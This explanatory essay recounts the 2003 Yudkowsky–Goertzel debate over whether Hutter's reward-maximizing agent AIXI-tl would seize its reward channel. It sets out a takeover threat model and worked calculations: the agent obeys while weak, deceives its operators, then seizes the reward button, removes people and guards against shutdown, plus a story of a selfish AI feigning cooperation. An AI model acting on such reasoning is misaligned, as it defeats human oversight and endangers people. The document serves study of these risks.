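# The 2003 Yudkowsky–Goertzel Debate over Whether AIXI-tl Would Seize Its Reward

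## What is AIXI-tl, and why were Yudkowsky and Goertzel arguing about it?

In 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel debated by email how to build an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that would not harm people. Much of the debate concerned AIXI-tl, a mathematical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter for an agent that only maximizes reward. Yudkowsky argued that a capable enough AIXI-tl would take control of the source of its reward, and that a designer who missed this was not ready to build an AI more capable than people. Goertzel doubted that anyone needed a theory of machine morality before experimenting with real systems, or could write one yet.

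Both men wanted to build general AI, a system that can learn and reason across subjects as people do. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit. Goertzel had been chief technology officer of the company Webmind, and by 2003 his team was building a general AI system, Novamente. They already knew each other's work. *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length document from 2001, set out Yudkowsky's ideas on "Friendly AI", his name for AI designed so that its goals stay good for people as it grows more capable. He treated this as a problem to solve before the AI exists, because some design errors would stay hidden until it was too late to correct them. The document opens with praise from Goertzel, who called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years".

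The argument took place on a mailing list. Many of the people who discussed general AI at the time used two lists, SL4 and the AGI list. SL4 covered superhuman AI and its consequences, while the AGI list was for people trying to build artificial general intelligence.

### AIXI, the ideal agent

AIXI-tl is a cut-down version of AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run. Hutter presented both in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000). *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007), a technical report that he dated 17 January 2003 and later revised, gives a fuller account.

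In each cycle, the agent performs an action and the environment returns an input, which consists of an ordinary observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Hutter models the agent and the environment as two computers joined by two tapes, one carrying actions to the environment and the other carrying inputs to the agent. Each computer also has a private work tape that the other cannot read.

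The agent's task is to collect as much total reward as it can over a number of future cycles, called the horizon. In Hutter's example, the agent plays a series of chess games. Each cycle is one move, and the only reward is a 1 for winning a game. An agent that maximized only the next reward would play very badly, because most moves bring no reward. An agent with a horizon much longer than a game would try to win as many games as possible.

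An agent that knew exactly how its environment worked could calculate the best action. AIXI doesn't know this, so it considers every computer program that could be producing its inputs, drops those that contradict what has happened so far, and gives each of the rest a weight of 2^(−length), with length counted in bits. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024 and a 13-bit program gets 1/8,192. Shorter programs are simpler explanations, so this weighting is a numerical form of Occam's razor. Ray Solomonoff had worked it out in the 1960s for predicting sequences, and Hutter extended it to an agent that acts.

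In cycle k, AIXI chooses its action yₖ as follows, where m is the last cycle of its horizon, x is an input, and r is the reward inside that input.

yₖ = argmax(yₖ) Σ(xₖ) max(yₖ₊₁) Σ(xₖ₊₁) … max(yₘ) Σ(xₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · ξ(y₁x₁ … yₘxₘ)

The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the weight of one possible course of events. It is the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs that would answer the actions y₁ to yₘ with exactly the inputs x₁ to xₘ.
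- The square bracket is the total reward in that course of events, from the present cycle to the horizon.
- Each Σ adds up the results over all the inputs that might arrive at that point.
- Each "max" assumes that the agent will take the best available action when that later cycle comes.
- "Argmax" picks the present action for which the whole calculation gives the largest number.

AIXI chooses the action with the highest weighted reward across all the programs that fit the history, not just the shortest one. Suppose that only the 10-bit and the 13-bit program fit. Under the 10-bit program, action A brings a reward of 1 and action B brings 0. Under the 13-bit program, A brings 0 and B brings 20. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so A scores 8 × 1 = 8 and B scores 1 × 20 = 20, and AIXI chooses B.

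The agent receives its reward on the same input tape as its other perceptions. Hutter expected people to supply the reward, writing that eventually "we (humans) will be the environment" and that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". Yudkowsky's argument about reward starts from how AIXI's formula treats this input. The formula includes the number that arrives but no term for what those people wanted, and AIXI weighs every hypothesis about what makes that number large, including hypotheses about the person, button and wire that deliver it.

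AIXI is uncomputable because no procedure can finish sorting through all possible programs. Hutter described it as "only asymptotically computable", which suggests that a computer could get closer and closer to it. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that this description was too strong. Even a computer that can keep revising its answer forever is not guaranteed to settle on AIXI's action, though it can settle on an action for a version of AIXI that falls short of the best expected reward by a small margin.

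Hutter also wrote in the report that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", and he thought the choice of programming language for measuring length made only a slight difference. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by the same two researchers, showed that the choice can matter greatly. AIXI can score close to the minimum on a standard measure of intelligence if that measure is based on a different language from AIXI's own. These results came twelve years after Yudkowsky and Goertzel's argument.

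### AIXI-tl, the computable version

AIXI-tl, which Hutter writes AIXItl, considers only programs of length at most l that run for at most t steps per cycle. Hutter considered but rejected the obvious way to apply such limits, which is to keep AIXI's formula and count only short, fast programs for the environment. The resulting agent would do at least as well as other agents that search every possibility by brute force, but he noted that a brute-force chess player with a reasonable amount of time plays very poorly.

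AIXI-tl compares programs that might be the agent, rather than programs that might be the environment, as AIXI does. In every cycle, each candidate program proposes an action and a rating, its estimate of the total reward it would earn up to the horizon if it controlled the agent's actions. AIXI-tl then takes the action with the highest rating.

Under this rule alone, a useless program could win every cycle by rating itself at a billion. Hutter therefore admits only programs that come with a mathematical proof that they never overrate themselves. In every cycle, and after every possible history, the rating must be no higher than the program's true expected reward, calculated with AIXI's simplicity weights. Underrating is allowed, and since Hutter assumes that rewards are never negative, a rating of zero is never too high.

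The procedure runs like this:

1. Before the first cycle, go through every string of symbols of a fixed length, check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overrates itself, and keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Throw out any program longer than l.
3. Alter the remaining programs so that any program that has not answered within t steps stops, with a rating of zero and an arbitrary action.
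4. In each cycle, run all of them on the history so far and perform the action of the one with the highest rating.
5. Read the next observation and reward, then return to step 4.

AIXI-tl requires an enormous amount of computation. Each cycle takes time on the order of t·2^l, because AIXI-tl runs about 2^l programs for up to t steps each. For programs of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, 2^l has 302 digits. The initial search for proofs takes far longer, since a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

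Hutter proved that AIXI-tl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program within the limits l and t that has a short enough proof that it never overrates itself. This means that AIXI-tl's rating is always at least as high as that program's. The theorem compares only these ratings, which are guaranteed minimum estimates of expected reward, not the reward that the two agents would actually collect in a given world. AIXI-tl also needs about 2^l times as long as any one of its rivals, so it exceeds the time limit that it sets for them.

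Hutter lists further gaps. A program might act well but be unable to justify its actions with a high rating. Another might never overrate itself but have no proof of this, or only a very long one. The winning program can also change from one cycle to the next, so a program may have to continue from a position that a different program created. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game halfway through.

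Even so, Hutter wrote that if any program within the limits can outperform human intelligence, AIXI-tl will too, given a very large constant factor of extra time. People can therefore debate how a superhuman reward maximizer would behave without knowing how to build a practical one.

### Why they argued about this design

*AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a page of excerpts from the AGI list on Hutter's website, includes a description of AIXI-tl from the period. According to this description, AIXI-tl searches the space of all programs of a given length, evaluates each one, then chooses the best and runs it. The overhead of trying all the others is so large that the writer found the work "more exciting theoretically than pragmatically". The excerpts are unsigned, but this passage is very probably Goertzel's, because the writer claims credit for a definition that Goertzel is known for, in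 which intelligence means being able to achieve complex goals in complex environments.

That outline is fair, but it omits the proof that a program does not overestimate its own performance, and the fact that AIXI-tl chooses a program afresh in every cycle. Another contributor thought the computing requirements were less prohibitive than the mathematics implied, and estimated that human-level AI built along these lines might be practical on ordinary silicon chips.

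If the passage is his, Goertzel was drawn to Hutter's work for theoretical reasons. His definition of intelligence was one of a family based on maximizing some quantity while interacting with an environment, and he thought Hutter's mathematics could handle the whole family in much the same way. The work also supported his view that general intelligence is an unsolvable problem without infinite computing power, so any real system will be better at some goals than at others. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin later edited *Artificial General Intelligence*, the book in which Hutter's report appeared in 2007.

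Yudkowsky used AIXI-tl as a test case because Hutter had defined it completely. He complained that whenever he pointed out a flaw in someone's plan for safe AI, the person could reply that the real system would have some extra feature to deal with it. Nobody could say that about AIXI-tl. Yudkowsky also thought that anyone who understood a kind of thinking well enough to program it should be able to see at once whether AIXI had it. He asked whether Goertzel would accept that he was not yet ready to create an AI beyond human level if Yudkowsky could show that Goertzel's training approach, applied to AIXI, would lead to human extinction, and Goertzel had not seen it coming. Goertzel did not accept AIXI as a fair test of his work on Novamente, which he said his team understood far better.

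### What survives of the exchange

The argument took place on the AGI list, although people sometimes associate it with SL4, understandably, since the same people wrote to both. In May 2003, for instance, Bill Hibbard sent both lists his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), which attacked the Singularity Institute's proposals. Yudkowsky replied to both on 10 May, and a message from Hibbard on 26 May quotes Goertzel's comments. That dispute also touched on AI that learns from reward, but it was a separate one.

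In April 2002, Hutter invited another mailing list to discuss his work, in a message that Wei Dai (2002) quotes in *Re: decision theory papers*. Hutter's web page for *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* links to the AGI list's discussion and dates it to "2002, 2003".

Two of Yudkowsky's messages contain much of the exchange. Both date from 2003, but the exact days, the thread titles, and whether either message also went to SL4 are uncertain. One is a long reply to Goertzel that quotes him passage by passage. The other is a reply to Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Goertzel also mentioned Legg in the argument, as someone who expected more from mathematical theory than Goertzel did.

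In the messages, Yudkowsky made two easily confused claims about Hutter's design. One, about competence, was that humans could do some fair, physically possible task, scored purely by reward, that AIXI-tl could not. He also claimed more broadly that humans could easily solve a whole class of problems that AIXI could not solve even in principle. Goertzel replied to the broader claim that he did not see this and did not believe it. Legg guessed that the task might involve Gödel statements, which are true but unprovable within a given formal system. Yudkowsky said it did not, because AIXI-tl would move to a more complex way of reasoning after being marked wrong on one such statement. He expected it to beat humans at any fair contest of that sort.

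Yudkowsky had in mind something closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. AIXI-tl runs into trouble when it plays against a copy of itself. Each program it considers has only t steps per cycle, while a complete AIXI-tl needs about 2^l times as many, so none of those programs can work out what the copy will do by simulating it.

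Yudkowsky also argued that AIXI-tl could be dangerous even if it didn't fail at anything. In his view, people could train it by reward, see it behave just as they hoped, and be killed by it once it no longer needed them.

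## Why would AIXI-tl take control of its reward, and does the argument hold?

Yudkowsky's prediction about AIXI-tl does not depend on a bug or on any hostility toward people. The agent would take control of its reward because doing so earns more reward. The argument has four steps:

1. The agent values only the reward number. Hutter defined it that way.
2. As it learns about the world, the agent works out what physically produces the number. This is the reward channel: the part of the input that carries the reward, and the person, button and wire behind it.
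3. While the agent is weak, it earns most by pleasing its operators, who can withhold reward or switch it off.
4. Once the agent is strong enough, it earns more by controlling the channel itself and removing anyone who could interrupt it.

Researchers call this wireheading: getting reward by taking over the channel and not by doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

Step 2 and the seizure of the channel in step 4 are reconstructions based on Hutter's definition. In his two main messages of 2003, Yudkowsky described step 3 and the result of step 4. He warned of a "silent catastrophic failure", in which the AI "appears to be learning everything just fine" until it becomes superintelligent and wipes out humanity. He offered to demonstrate such a failure in AIXI, but did not explain in those messages how the agent would get from reward to extinction.

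### The selfish AI

Yudkowsky illustrated silent failure with a different machine. In his example, a programmer believes that all morality rests on rational self-interest and that an AI can improve itself at most linearly. So the programmer builds an absolutely selfish AI, tells it that cooperation serves its interests, and punishes it whenever it doesn't cooperate. The AI relies on the programmer for most of its information, so it cooperates, and the programmer sees what the theory predicted.

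Past a certain level of intelligence, the AI notices two mistakes. It could gain more by turning people into "computronium", matter rearranged to do computing, than by trading with them. Its intelligence is also growing faster than the programmer thinks. By then it understands deception, because explaining why cooperation is beneficial requires explaining the cheating it guards against. It invents a plausible theory of a rich economy shared by humans and AI, and presents this as its latest thinking. It realizes that the programmer expects it to become at most as intelligent as Einstein, so it offers to design a much better antibiotic if it may experiment with protein synthesis.

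In Yudkowsky's story, the whole solar system is computronium a year later. He thought it would take much less time, but said a year because he knew Goertzel disagreed with him about how fast an AI would improve itself.

The selfish AI has no reward button, so the story supports steps 3 and 4 but not step 2. It shows that good behavior in training is weak evidence of cooperation, because a cooperative AI and a selfish one would both behave well while the programmer had power over them. Yudkowsky made the same point on SL4 on 29 May 2003, in a message that Hibbard (2003) quotes in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. Hibbard had proposed an AI that would learn from experts to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky replied that huge numbers of tiny mannequins would satisfy such an AI, and that it would seem to work while it lacked the power to replace people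 with mannequins or calculated that it would lose the fight.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that an obedient agent earns a reward of 0.9 per cycle. Trying to seize the reward channel takes 20 cycles, during which the agent earns nothing. The attempt succeeds with probability p, and the agent then earns 1 per cycle. If the attempt fails, the agent never earns anything again.

Over 1,000 cycles, obedience earns 900. Seizure earns 980 if it succeeds, so its expected total is 980p. Seizure is the better choice when 980p exceeds 900, which means when p is above about 0.92. The length of the horizon changes the result:

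| Horizon (cycles) | Reward from obedience | Chance of success above which seizure pays |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | Never pays |
| 300 | 270 | 0.96 |
| 500 | 450 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.90 |

Even if the agent is certain to succeed, it gains from taking control of its reward only if its horizon exceeds 200 cycles, because it needs that long to recover the reward it gave up. If its chance of success is below 0.9, it will not try, however long the horizon.

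The agent can also wait. Suppose that its chance of success is 0.5 now but will be 0.99 after 100 cycles. Over 1,000 cycles, seizing now is worth 490 and obeying throughout is worth 900. Obeying for 100 cycles and then seizing is worth 90 + 0.99 × 880, or about 961, which makes it the best of the three plans. Waiting would still be better if the chance of success were already 0.95, since seizing at once would then be worth 931. AIXI's formula includes rewards from later cycles, so it can find plans that delay the seizure.

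The agent's choice also depends on how much reward the operators give it. If they give 0.5 per cycle, the agent will attempt a seizure when its chance of success is only slightly better than even. If they give 0.99, even a seizure that is certain to succeed isn't worthwhile until the horizon passes 2,000 cycles. An agent that received 1 in every cycle, and was sure this would continue, would have no reason to seize anything. But operators who always give the maximum cannot teach the agent anything, because its reward no longer depends on what it does.

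### Three conditions

Yudkowsky wrote that no one could formally prove silent failure, because it depends on the kinds of mistakes people tend to make. The argument holds for AIXI-tl only if three things are true.

First, the agent's actions must be able to affect the reward channel. They can't if, for example, a simple program scores the agent's chess games and the agent can only send moves. It can then earn more only by winning more. A person who scores the games is much easier to influence, since even an agent that can only send text might persuade, deceive or threaten them. AIXI's formula treats all these ways of earning reward alike, because it counts only the reward the agent receives.

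Second, the agent must learn that seizing its reward would work. Suppose it is considering whether its past rewards came because the operators approved or because someone pressed the button. Both explanations fit all of its normal training, because the operators press the button when they approve. The two explanations predict different results only if the agent presses the button itself.

AIXI is not guaranteed to find out whether seizing the button would increase its reward. Leike and Hutter explained in their 2015 work on AIXI's choice of programming language that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it never tries. In the worked example, the agent has a 0.99 chance of physically taking the button but is only 90% confident that the button determines its reward, so its overall chance of gaining reward by seizing it is 0.89. This is below the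 0.92 chance it gets from obeying, so it obeys.

This protection is fragile. If someone accidentally presses the button and triggers a reward, the agent can drop the approval explanation without ever having misbehaved. Operators could punish the agent whenever it reaches for the button, and it might then learn to leave the button alone. But those punishments would also fit the rule that it should leave the button alone only while someone is watching.

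Third, the agent's horizon must be long enough. A designer could shorten it, but the agent would then ignore any task whose reward arrives beyond the horizon. In the example, an agent that must plan more than 200 cycles ahead to do its job also plans far enough ahead to gain from a seizure that is certain to succeed.

### What the limits on time and length change

AIXI-tl will seize its reward only if some program within the limits l and t can plan the seizure. That program must also have the required proof about its ratings, and it must rate itself higher than any obedient program rates itself.

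The rating is a serious obstacle to seizure. Suppose waiting and then seizing the reward is really worth 961, and obedience is worth 900. If the seizing program can justify a rating of only 300, while an obedient program can justify 400, AIXI-tl will obey. AIXI-tl also chooses a program again in every cycle, so it might abandon a seizure halfway through if a program with other plans gave itself a higher rating during the 20 cycles without reward.

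Looser limits weaken these obstacles. Hutter showed that programs with the required proof can have ratings as close as one likes to the best achievable expected reward. He expected AIXI-tl to behave more and more like AIXI, "in some sense", as the limits on time, program length and proof length grow. So t and l can delay a seizure, much as physical weakness does in step 3. Limits tight enough to prevent one would probably rule out many useful long-term plans too.

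### Can an agent that does not understand itself find its reward wire?

A common objection is that AIXI could not carry out such a plan because it lacks a proper model of itself. AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses contains a full copy of it. AIXI-tl's candidate programs cannot simulate the whole agent either.

The agent's lack of a self-model doesn't block step 2. The operator, the button and most of the wire are outside the agent, so it can learn how they work, as it learns about doors or batteries, without a model of its own hardware. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating them. Such a player can still discover a trick that raises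 the score.

Wyeth and Hutter tried to prove that AIXI fails in the ways people commonly expect when it is part of its own environment. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as its own choices and looks for programs that explain its inputs. They studied a variant called joint AIXI, which looks for programs that explain the actions and inputs together, as if the same laws produced both.

In their test environment, the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and gets the same digit back as its reward. They proved that for some endless sequences of actions, joint AIXI never settles on the right prediction, whereas ordinary AIXI always does in this environment. Rescaling joint AIXI's predictions so that its probabilities add up to 1 removes the failure and lets it learn every deterministic computable environment. Whether this also works for environments with randomness is an open problem.

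The failure requires a sequence of actions chosen to confuse the agent, and no computer program could generate one. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter write that they do not know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. Their theorems are about prediction and prove nothing about reward seizure, so they neither confirm Yudkowsky's argument nor show that AIXI is too confused about itself to be dangerous.

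*Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, an online discussion of AIXI-tl's limits, considers connecting AIXI-tl's output to its source code, and points out that the result would no longer be AIXI-tl. One participant expected such an agent to perform very poorly, because it would start without a good model of self-modification and would very probably replace itself with something useless. If the agent changed its code before it tried to seize the reward button, it might therefore ruin itself first.

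### Hutter's comparison with hard drugs

Hutter discussed the problem too, in a short passage that also appears on pages 238–239 of his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents may increase their rewards by "psychologically manipulating" or threatening the people who teach them. He called this a general sociological problem that successful AI will cause, not one specific to AIXI, since any intelligence superior to humans can manipulate them.

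Hutter then considered an agent without people to manipulate, for example one whose rewards serve its survival. Such an agent "may directly hack into its reward feedback". He thought AIXI would probably resist doing so, because the hack is unlikely to help it survive in the long term. He compared this to most people avoiding hard drugs because of the long-term consequences.

Hutter and Yudkowsky disagree less here than the comparison with drugs suggests. Hutter accepted that an agent might gain reward by controlling the people who provide it, which is a large part of step 4, but he did not say that the agent would kill them. His reassurance covers only direct hacking of the reward, and it depends on the assumption that hacking shortens the agent's life.

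The comparison works where that assumption is true. A robot might give itself a reward of 1 per cycle but neglect its battery and stop after 100 cycles. It would earn 100, when it could have earned 900 by obeying. AIXI with a horizon of 1,000 cycles would reject this plan for the same reason a sensible person might refuse heroin.

But the robot could hack its reward and keep charging its battery. People also have reasons to avoid drugs that AIXI lacks. They care about their children, their work and other things besides pleasure, while AIXI cares only about reward. They know that addiction could damage their judgment and change what they want, but a high reward does neither to AIXI, which keeps calculating by the same formula. AIXI values survival only for the reward it brings. If it has a long horizon, it has good reason to avoid a hack that would destroy it, but just as much reason to look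 for one that would last.

### What would AIXI-tl do after taking control?

People who accept that AIXI-tl would seize its reward still disagree about what it would do next. Some expect it only to press its reward button, while others expect it to keep acquiring resources or attack people to protect the button.

The argument that AIXI-tl would stay idle starts from the premise that its reward can't exceed 1. Once it gets 1 in every cycle by pressing the button, no other plan can earn more, so it has no reason to build or conquer anything. It might do nothing else until its power ran out.

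That would be true if nothing could ever interrupt the reward. But suppose each cycle carries a 1 in 10,000 chance that the reward ends for good, for example because someone uses the off switch or the power station fails. Over 1,000 cycles, the agent then expects about 952 cycles of reward. If it could cut the risk to one in a million, it would expect more than 999. It would gain by giving up as many as 47 cycles of reward to do this, and if it could improve its defenses while still pressing the button, almost any reduction in risk would be worthwhile.

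Attacking people would not always be the agent's best defense, because an attack can fail. The agent might instead hide the button or leave Earth with it. *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games* describes a related argument by the researcher Daniel Dewey that an agent dependent on people for its rewards will try to replace those people with a more reliable mechanism.

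The agent must also foresee the danger. It can learn to guard the button and the wire from ordinary experience, because it will have seen rewards stop when something comes loose. But it may get no such warning before the computer that runs it fails. Hutter noted that a robot will try to maintain itself if faults lower its reward, but a robot that works perfectly until its battery dies has too little time to learn. He concluded that robots need some built-in ability to survive. AIXI-tl might therefore guard its button but let its own computer overheat.

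AIXI has something like a concept of death, though an indirect one. Some of the programs it considers eventually stop producing inputs, so the total weight of the possible next inputs is less than the weight of the history so far. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this shortfall is naturally read as the agent's estimate of its probability of dying.

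On this reading, death adds nothing to an agent's total reward, so the range of possible rewards affects whether AIXI protects itself. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an agent that dies loses whatever it would have earned, so it has a reason to stay alive. If they run from −1 to 0, death is at least as good as any other outcome. An agent that had seized its reward channel and fixed its reward at 0 would then be indifferent between living and dying, and would have no reason to defend itself.

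Even if AIXI-tl did end up idle, it might remove its operators first. In step 4, it does this to gain control of the button, before the question of what to do with the rest of its time arises.

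## What did Goertzel reply, and what divided the two?

Goertzel's replies survive mainly as quotations in Yudkowsky's long message, and he does not say in any of them whether AIXI-tl would seize its reward. He argued instead about what such a failure would prove. He came closest to giving a view on the claim itself in a May 2009 blog post about reinforcement learning (training a system by reward). According to Tyler's *Ben G on reinforcement-learning and the wirehead problem* (2009), Goertzel described reward-seeking as planning for a future that you will consider good once you are in it, and criticized it as prone to wireheading. An agent that plans this way can succeed by changing its future judgment instead of the world.

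Goertzel did not think people were reinforcement-learning systems. Tyler thought they were, and cited the many people who avoid drugs as evidence that such a system need not come to value reward itself. Welch (2009), in *A Response to Ben Goertzel's blog post on Reinforcement Learning*, also held that people are reward-seeking machines. By 2009 Goertzel accepted a general version of the danger, but that is weak evidence of what he thought in 2003.

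### Did anyone need a theory of AI morality first?

In a May 2002 essay, Goertzel (2002) proposed giving Novamente its values partly through programming and partly through experience-based teaching. He also criticized Yudkowsky's design, in which being good to humans is the top goal and everything else, even the AI's own survival, is a means to it. Goertzel believed that stable minds keep their most abstract values at the top. For example, an AI might hold "value life" as a basic value and derive "value human life" from it. He expected an AI with such a specific top goal as Yudkowsky's to overturn its values as it rewrote itself.

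In 2003 Yudkowsky tried to sum up Goertzel's position. By his account, Goertzel believed that programmers teach an AI morality by giving it the right feedback and learn about the deep issues by raising a young AI. He also took Goertzel to believe that an informal theory is enough to start with, and that the hard part is getting AI to work at all.

Goertzel called this "almost a good summary" but said that it missed "the extent of my uncertainty". He was not sure that an informal theory would be good enough all the way. He thought a systematic theory might be necessary, but he would have to understand general AI much better before concluding that it was, and he expected to gain that understanding only by experimenting. He was also unsure whether anyone in 2003 knew enough to write one.

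Yudkowsky replied that Goertzel was still relying on experiments to find out whether he needed a theory, and that some mistakes would never show up in experiments. The programmer of the selfish AI, for example, would get every result he expected until it was too late. Yudkowsky added that he had originally expected to find AI hard to get wrong, in which case he could have relaxed.

He was right about errors that leave no trace in an AI's behavior, but some errors can be detected. A weak AI might try to grab its reward too early and fail, or its makers might find something alarming when they examine its workings. Experiments can therefore reveal the need for a theory, though a run of good results doesn't rule out that need. Without experiments, however, it is hard to know whether a theory describes the systems that people will actually build.

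### How likely was a silent failure?

Goertzel granted that silent failure was possible ("Clearly this could happen"), but said he had found nothing in Yudkowsky's writings that led to even a rough, intuitive estimate of its probability.

Yudkowsky answered that a formal proof was impossible, but that every error about AI morality he had come across could be extended to a failure of this type. This is some evidence that the pattern is common, but it doesn't give a probability. Yudkowsky chose the cases and worked out the extensions himself, and none of the AIs existed.

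In the 2002 essay, Goertzel wrote that no scientific or mathematical framework could yet give the probability that an AI with Yudkowsky's goal system would go wrong as it modified itself, but his intuition was that the probability was "extremely high". Each man thought the other's approach would probably fail, and neither could calculate the probability. Goertzel saw this as a reason to build early systems and learn more, while Yudkowsky saw it as a reason not to attempt an AI beyond human level yet.

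### The "practice loss"

Yudkowsky wanted Goertzel to count a failure to spot AIXI's danger as a "practice loss", a defeat that did no harm but should change how Goertzel worked. Yudkowsky said he had suffered one himself and had changed his behavior because of it. Goertzel could keep working on Novamente but would have to put off any attempt at an AI beyond human level.

Goertzel replied that he had not thought very hard about AIXI or AIXI-tl. He was typing his emails at about 90 words a minute between more urgent tasks, and he had to leave in half an hour for a meeting about funding. He argued that what he noticed about AIXI in a few spare moments was little indication of what he and his team would notice in Novamente.

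Yudkowsky said that he hadn't thought very hard about AIXI either, and had noticed three fundamental points on first reading its definition. He called AIXI an "acid test" of intuitions, arguing that a person who could not see deadly structure in it would not know how to build safe structure into Novamente. He took Goertzel's lack of time as further evidence that Goertzel wasn't ready, since dangers do not go away just because researchers are too busy to think about them.

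### Does missing a flaw in AIXI-tl show that someone is not ready?

A practice loss is weaker evidence that a researcher is unready if ready researchers often lose too. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher has a 50% chance of being ready, and that unready researchers miss the flaw 90% of the time. If ready researchers who glance at AIXI between meetings miss it half the time, a miss lowers the chance that this one is ready to about 36%. If ready researchers who study AIXI for a week miss it only 10% of the time, a miss after a week's study lowers the chance to 10%. This supports Goertzel's objection. He had not studied AIXI, so his failure to spot the flaw would have been weak evidence. It would have been stronger if he had accepted the challenge, studied AIXI for a week and still seen nothing.

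The inference also assumes that the skill carries over from one design to another. Yudkowsky thought it must, because AIXI is so simple. But engineers often understand a machine they have built better than a simpler one they haven't. Novamente was also not a pure reward maximizer, so it would not necessarily share a flaw that follows from AIXI's formula.

Bill Hibbard later made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's method. In a June 2006 message in *Two draft papers*, he told Yudkowsky that he was "not demonstrating a general problem" but relying on specific examples (Hibbard, 2006). Hibbard was answering Yudkowsky's old complaint that people could always appeal to some unspecified improvement.

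One version of Yudkowsky's inference survives these objections because it concerns the training strategy rather than the design. If Goertzel planned to judge an AI's morality by how it behaved under feedback, and a weak AIXI-tl would behave just as well, then good behavior cannot distinguish a safe AI from one like AIXI-tl. Novamente's good behavior would therefore not show that it was safe, unless its makers could identify a feature that made it different from AIXI-tl and check that the feature worked. Goertzel's team might have been able to do this, since they could program values into Novamente and inspect it. But besides knowing Novamente well, they would have needed to know what to look for, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could know this without a theory.

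### The problems that AIXI-tl supposedly cannot solve

Goertzel also rejected Yudkowsky's separate claim that people can easily solve some problems that AIXI cannot. His disbelief was understandable, since Hutter had described AIXI-tl as "still superior to any other time t and space l bounded agent". But Hutter's theorem concerns only ratings, so it does not rule out such problems.

Shane Legg's guess about Gödel statements would have been a familiar way to separate people from machines. People may seem to have an advantage because they can "see" that a statement is true when the formal system can't prove it. Yudkowsky rejected this because people can prove only that the statement is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that too. People believe the system is consistent because nobody has found a contradiction so far, and AIXI-tl can also generalize from experience in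 this way.

He thought people might even do worse, because someone who had correctly answered "true" to a long series of Gödel statements would probably also answer "true" to the one about their own reasoning, which would make it false.

The Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy was closer to what he had in mind. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the victim 0. A player scores more by betraying whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 or 1 instead of 0. Two players who reason like this get 1 each. But a player who knows that the other is an exact copy can reason that both will make the same choice, so each will get either 3 or 1, and cooperating is better.

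The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had called this kind of reasoning superrationality. Yudkowsky extended it into the Golden Law, under which you work out the value of an action as if every sufficiently similar decision process also took it. In *Status of Superrationality*, posted to another mailing list, he described this as acting as if your decision controlled not just your own body but the output of the mathematical object that your mind embodies. The law doesn't require caring about the other player. Wei Dai pointed out that game theorists did not generally accept superrationality. Yudkowsky answered that Dai's own rule, which weights each possible state of the world by its probability given the choice, already led to superrationality.

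AIXI might not fail if the game went on for many rounds. In Hutter's formula, the input in a cycle can depend on the agent's action in that same cycle, so AIXI can consider the hypothesis that the other player always makes the same move as itself. If the only rival hypothesis is that the other player always betrays, cooperating once as a test lowers AIXI's reward by at most 1. If the moves do match, cooperation gains 2 in every round, or 200 over 100 rounds, so the test is worthwhile even if AIXI gives the matching hypothesis a probability of only 1%. The copy would run the same test at the same moment, and both would learn to cooperate. Yudkowsky's example is therefore strongest when the players meet only once and have no earlier rounds to learn from.

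Later writers offered other cases. The game in *failures of an embodied aixi* requires an agent to rewrite its own source code, which AIXI-tl cannot do because its design places its code outside the world it acts on. *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* describes a game with two buttons, one of which always pays a dollar. Before each choice the player sees a random-looking 512-bit string, which is the output of a standard scrambling function, SHA-512. After the choice the player sees the 256-bit input. A person can ignore the strings and press the button that pays. The proposed difficulty for AIXI-tl is that the strings follow a rule, but working out the input from the output takes far too much computing. These games give some support to Yudkowsky's broad claim, but an agent that loses them could still be competent enough at other things to seize its reward.

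### Yudkowsky's appeal to unpublished theory

Goertzel agreed that AI morality was "a deep and nonobvious challenge" and said that Yudkowsky had done a great job of demonstrating this. But he did not agree that Yudkowsky's published writings had shown that AI morality had no significant chance of going right by accident. Yudkowsky conceded the point and said that his conclusion came from a theory that he had not written down and that would take a book to explain.

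He did give an outline, in which a moral AI must contain a critical program, or string of information, much too long to arise by chance. People could supply it only by transferring it from existing humans or by recreating human evolution to an impossible degree of precision. Even an AI that merely didn't kill anyone would need a string that was shorter but still too long to arise by chance.

Goertzel was not relying on pure chance, though, because teaching an AI by living and working with it is an attempt to transfer something from existing humans. The outline leaves open whether teaching could transfer enough of it without a theory of what needed to be transferred.

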